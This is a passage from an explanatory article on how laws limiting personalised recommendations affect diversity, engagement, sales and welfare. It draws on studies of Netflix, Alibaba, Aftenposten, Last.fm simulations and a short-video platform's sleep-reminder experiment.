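These results come from simulations, and most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held shares in it. They think the simulations probably underestimate the losses, because users might trust worse recommendations less. Even so, a 12 percent loss is far smaller than Alibaba's 81 percent. Netflix has thousands of titles while Alibaba has millions of products, the simulations left the "continue watching" row in place, and the Netflix figure includes titles that people found by searching.

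### When individuals and the public move in opposite directions

The Netflix figures describe the whole audience. One person's choices can become more varied while everyone's choices taken together become less so.

Suppose four people each watch four videos. One is the football fan from the earlier examples, and the others prefer news, cookery and music. A fully personalised feed gives each of them four videos on their favourite subject. A popularity feed gives everyone two football videos and two music videos. A mixed feed gives everyone one video on each subject.

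| Feed | HHI of each person's viewing | HHI of all viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Popular | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the platform replaces the personalised feed with the popular one, each person goes from watching one subject to two, but the group goes from four subjects to two, and news and cookery lose their entire audience. Switching back gives each person less variety and the group more, similar to what happened when Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations. The mixed feed avoids this conflict between individual and group variety, but it also makes everyone watch exactly the same things, which neither column shows.

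A little personalisation can spread readers' attention more widely, as Holzleitner and colleagues report from a test on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in the winter of 2023–24. The control group saw articles ranked by popularity, recency and recent click rates, while for the treatment group a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20 percent of the score. Editors still picked the top four articles by hand. The treatment group's clicks were spread slightly more evenly over the paper's sections, with a Gini coefficient of 0.542 compared with 0.552 for the control group.

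Such experiments run for only weeks, so researchers use simulations to study longer periods. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulations based on Amazon purchase histories, recommendations broadened individual purchases but concentrated overall demand on fewer products. The team revised the finding about individual purchases in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which added data from the music service Last.fm and tracked the simulated users month by month.

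In the new simulation, a user picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender system retrains on these choices every month for two years. Users with higher adoption rates ended up with more varied consumption, particularly on Last.fm. But at any given adoption rate, each person's consumption became less varied over time.

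The researchers blame the feedback loop for this narrowing, but their assumptions may explain much of it. The narrowing occurred at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations. When simulated users choose independently, 40 percent of the items they consider are popular with everyone and another 40 percent are items they have often chosen before, so the simulation is likely to produce repetition with or without a recommender.

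The measure of individual variety also has a weakness. It is a Gini coefficient calculated only over the items a person has consumed, so someone who buys only coffee and tea, in equal amounts, gets a perfect score for variety. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that, with one algorithm on Last.fm, variety appeared to rise because people spread their listening more evenly over music they already knew.

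The results for the public as a whole depended on the algorithm and the market. In the Amazon simulation, one algorithm made total purchases more concentrated, raising their Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In the Last.fm simulation, an algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's past choices increased variety for both individuals and the public. These simulations don't model a law like Article 38, because simulated users who ignore recommendations choose for themselves, whereas a real platform may replace personalised recommendations with a list of popular items.

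### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

Laws that keep personalisation but change what the feed contains carry a different risk. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed an experiment that a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran for a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

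The platform presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Instead, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treatment group than in the control group that week, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, so it had little data on their interest in it. When those users watched the reminders, the system gained that data and adjusted their feeds. Afterwards, the treatment group's feeds contained larger shares of games, anime and sport, which tend to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos, and smaller shares of news and books. Viewing of live streams, which the experiment's ranking change did not apply to, stayed the same.

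The changes in the feeds look small for such a large effect. Games gained the most, but only by less than one extra video among the roughly 400 an average user receives each day. The researchers believe the system also got better at picking videos within each category, and they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more. Only about 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, one clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached. Other researchers should try to repeat this result before anyone relies on its size.

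A law that requires platforms to add content to a personalised feed may also increase the time people spend on it. Suppose a diversity rule puts a report about a footballer's trial in a football fan's feed. If he watches it to the end, the system may register an interest in crime stories and add more of them. His feed would then be more varied, as the law intended, but he would also spend longer on it. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would limit this for minors by banning implicit engagement signals.

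### Lost sales and lost welfare

Critics of these laws can use the commercial results to argue that removing personalisation harms both small businesses and the people it is meant to protect. How much harm a law does depends on how many people it reaches. If 5 percent of Alibaba's customers switched personalisation off and small sellers lost 90 percent of the affected sales to them, those sellers would lose 4.5 percent of such sales overall. If an unpersonalised page were the default and 60 percent of customers kept it, the sellers would lose 54 percent. Both figures assume that these customers are typical, but people who choose to switch personalisation off probably valued the recommendations less than others.

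Data rules may hurt small firms in other ways. *How Privacy Rules Meant to Protect Consumers May Hurt Small Businesses* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes research which found that rules modelled on the EU's data protection law can raise compliance costs and reduce innovation. Article 38, however, puts compliance costs on the largest platforms, so it would affect small sellers mainly through lost visibility.

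Supporters of the laws reply that sales and engagement are poor measures of whether people are better off. If a home page never shows a customer a 100-yuan jacket that she would have bought, sales fall by 100 yuan. She is 20 yuan worse off if the jacket was worth 120 to her, but 30 yuan better off if she would have bought it on impulse and it was worth only 70 to her. She might also buy a similar jacket from another shop, which would then gain the sale the first seller lost.

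That reply makes a valid point about measurement, but it does not show that Alibaba's customers were better off. People usually open a shopping app to find something, and a 75 percent fall in clicks suggests that the new home page was much worse at helping them. Small sellers also lose out when a famous brand makes the sale instead. Data on returned goods and on what customers bought elsewhere would help show how much of the lost spending was worthwhile.

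At Aftenposten, readers without personalisation scrolled past 13 percent more articles than readers of the partly personalised version and clicked on 1 percent fewer. A company that counted articles shown, a common measure of engagement, would have recorded an increase even though its readers were working harder to find something to read.

The sleep reminders show the opposite problem. If Luo and colleagues are right, users watched more between 1 and 5 in the morning because the system had learned to choose videos they liked better, so the extra minutes may have brought them more enjoyment but less sleep. They leave open whether users were better or worse off, and Zielnicki and colleagues likewise draw no conclusions about welfare from Netflix's engagement figures.

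Whether customers keep paying for a service is a better guide than how many hours they watch, because they can reconsider a subscription every month. This measure would still miss harm to people who want to stop watching and find that they can't.

### What carries over to social media

Social networks would probably lose less than Alibaba did. Someone who turns off personalisation on Facebook still has posts from friends, pages and groups, whereas a shopper has no comparable list to fall back on. The chronological feed in the 2020 experiment cut time on Facebook by about 21 percent. Instagram's head put the loss of engagement at no more than 50 percent, which is still well below the fall in Alibaba's clicks.

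Popularity rankings' tendency to concentrate attention is more likely to carry over. A creator with a small audience has little chance of appearing in TikTok's European popularity feed. In a chronological feed, someone with 300 followers can still reach those who scroll far enough, and may reach more of them than under a ranking that favours larger accounts, but a newcomer with no followers reaches nobody. Lawmakers who want to protect small creators therefore need to consider what replaces the personalised feed. They could, for example, require a non-profiling feed to reserve some places for new accounts.

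The sleep experiment applies most directly to social media feeds, because it took place on a platform much like TikTok. Its finding about adding content applies to any system that keeps learning from what users do.

Engagement may be an even worse measure of welfare on social media than in shops. Users of X were fairly content with the engagement-based feed overall, but not with the political posts it selected for them. Those posts can also affect people who never see them, for instance by making readers more hostile to supporters of another party. A poor film recommendation mostly harms the person who watches the film, so data from Netflix or Alibaba can provide little evidence about harm to others.
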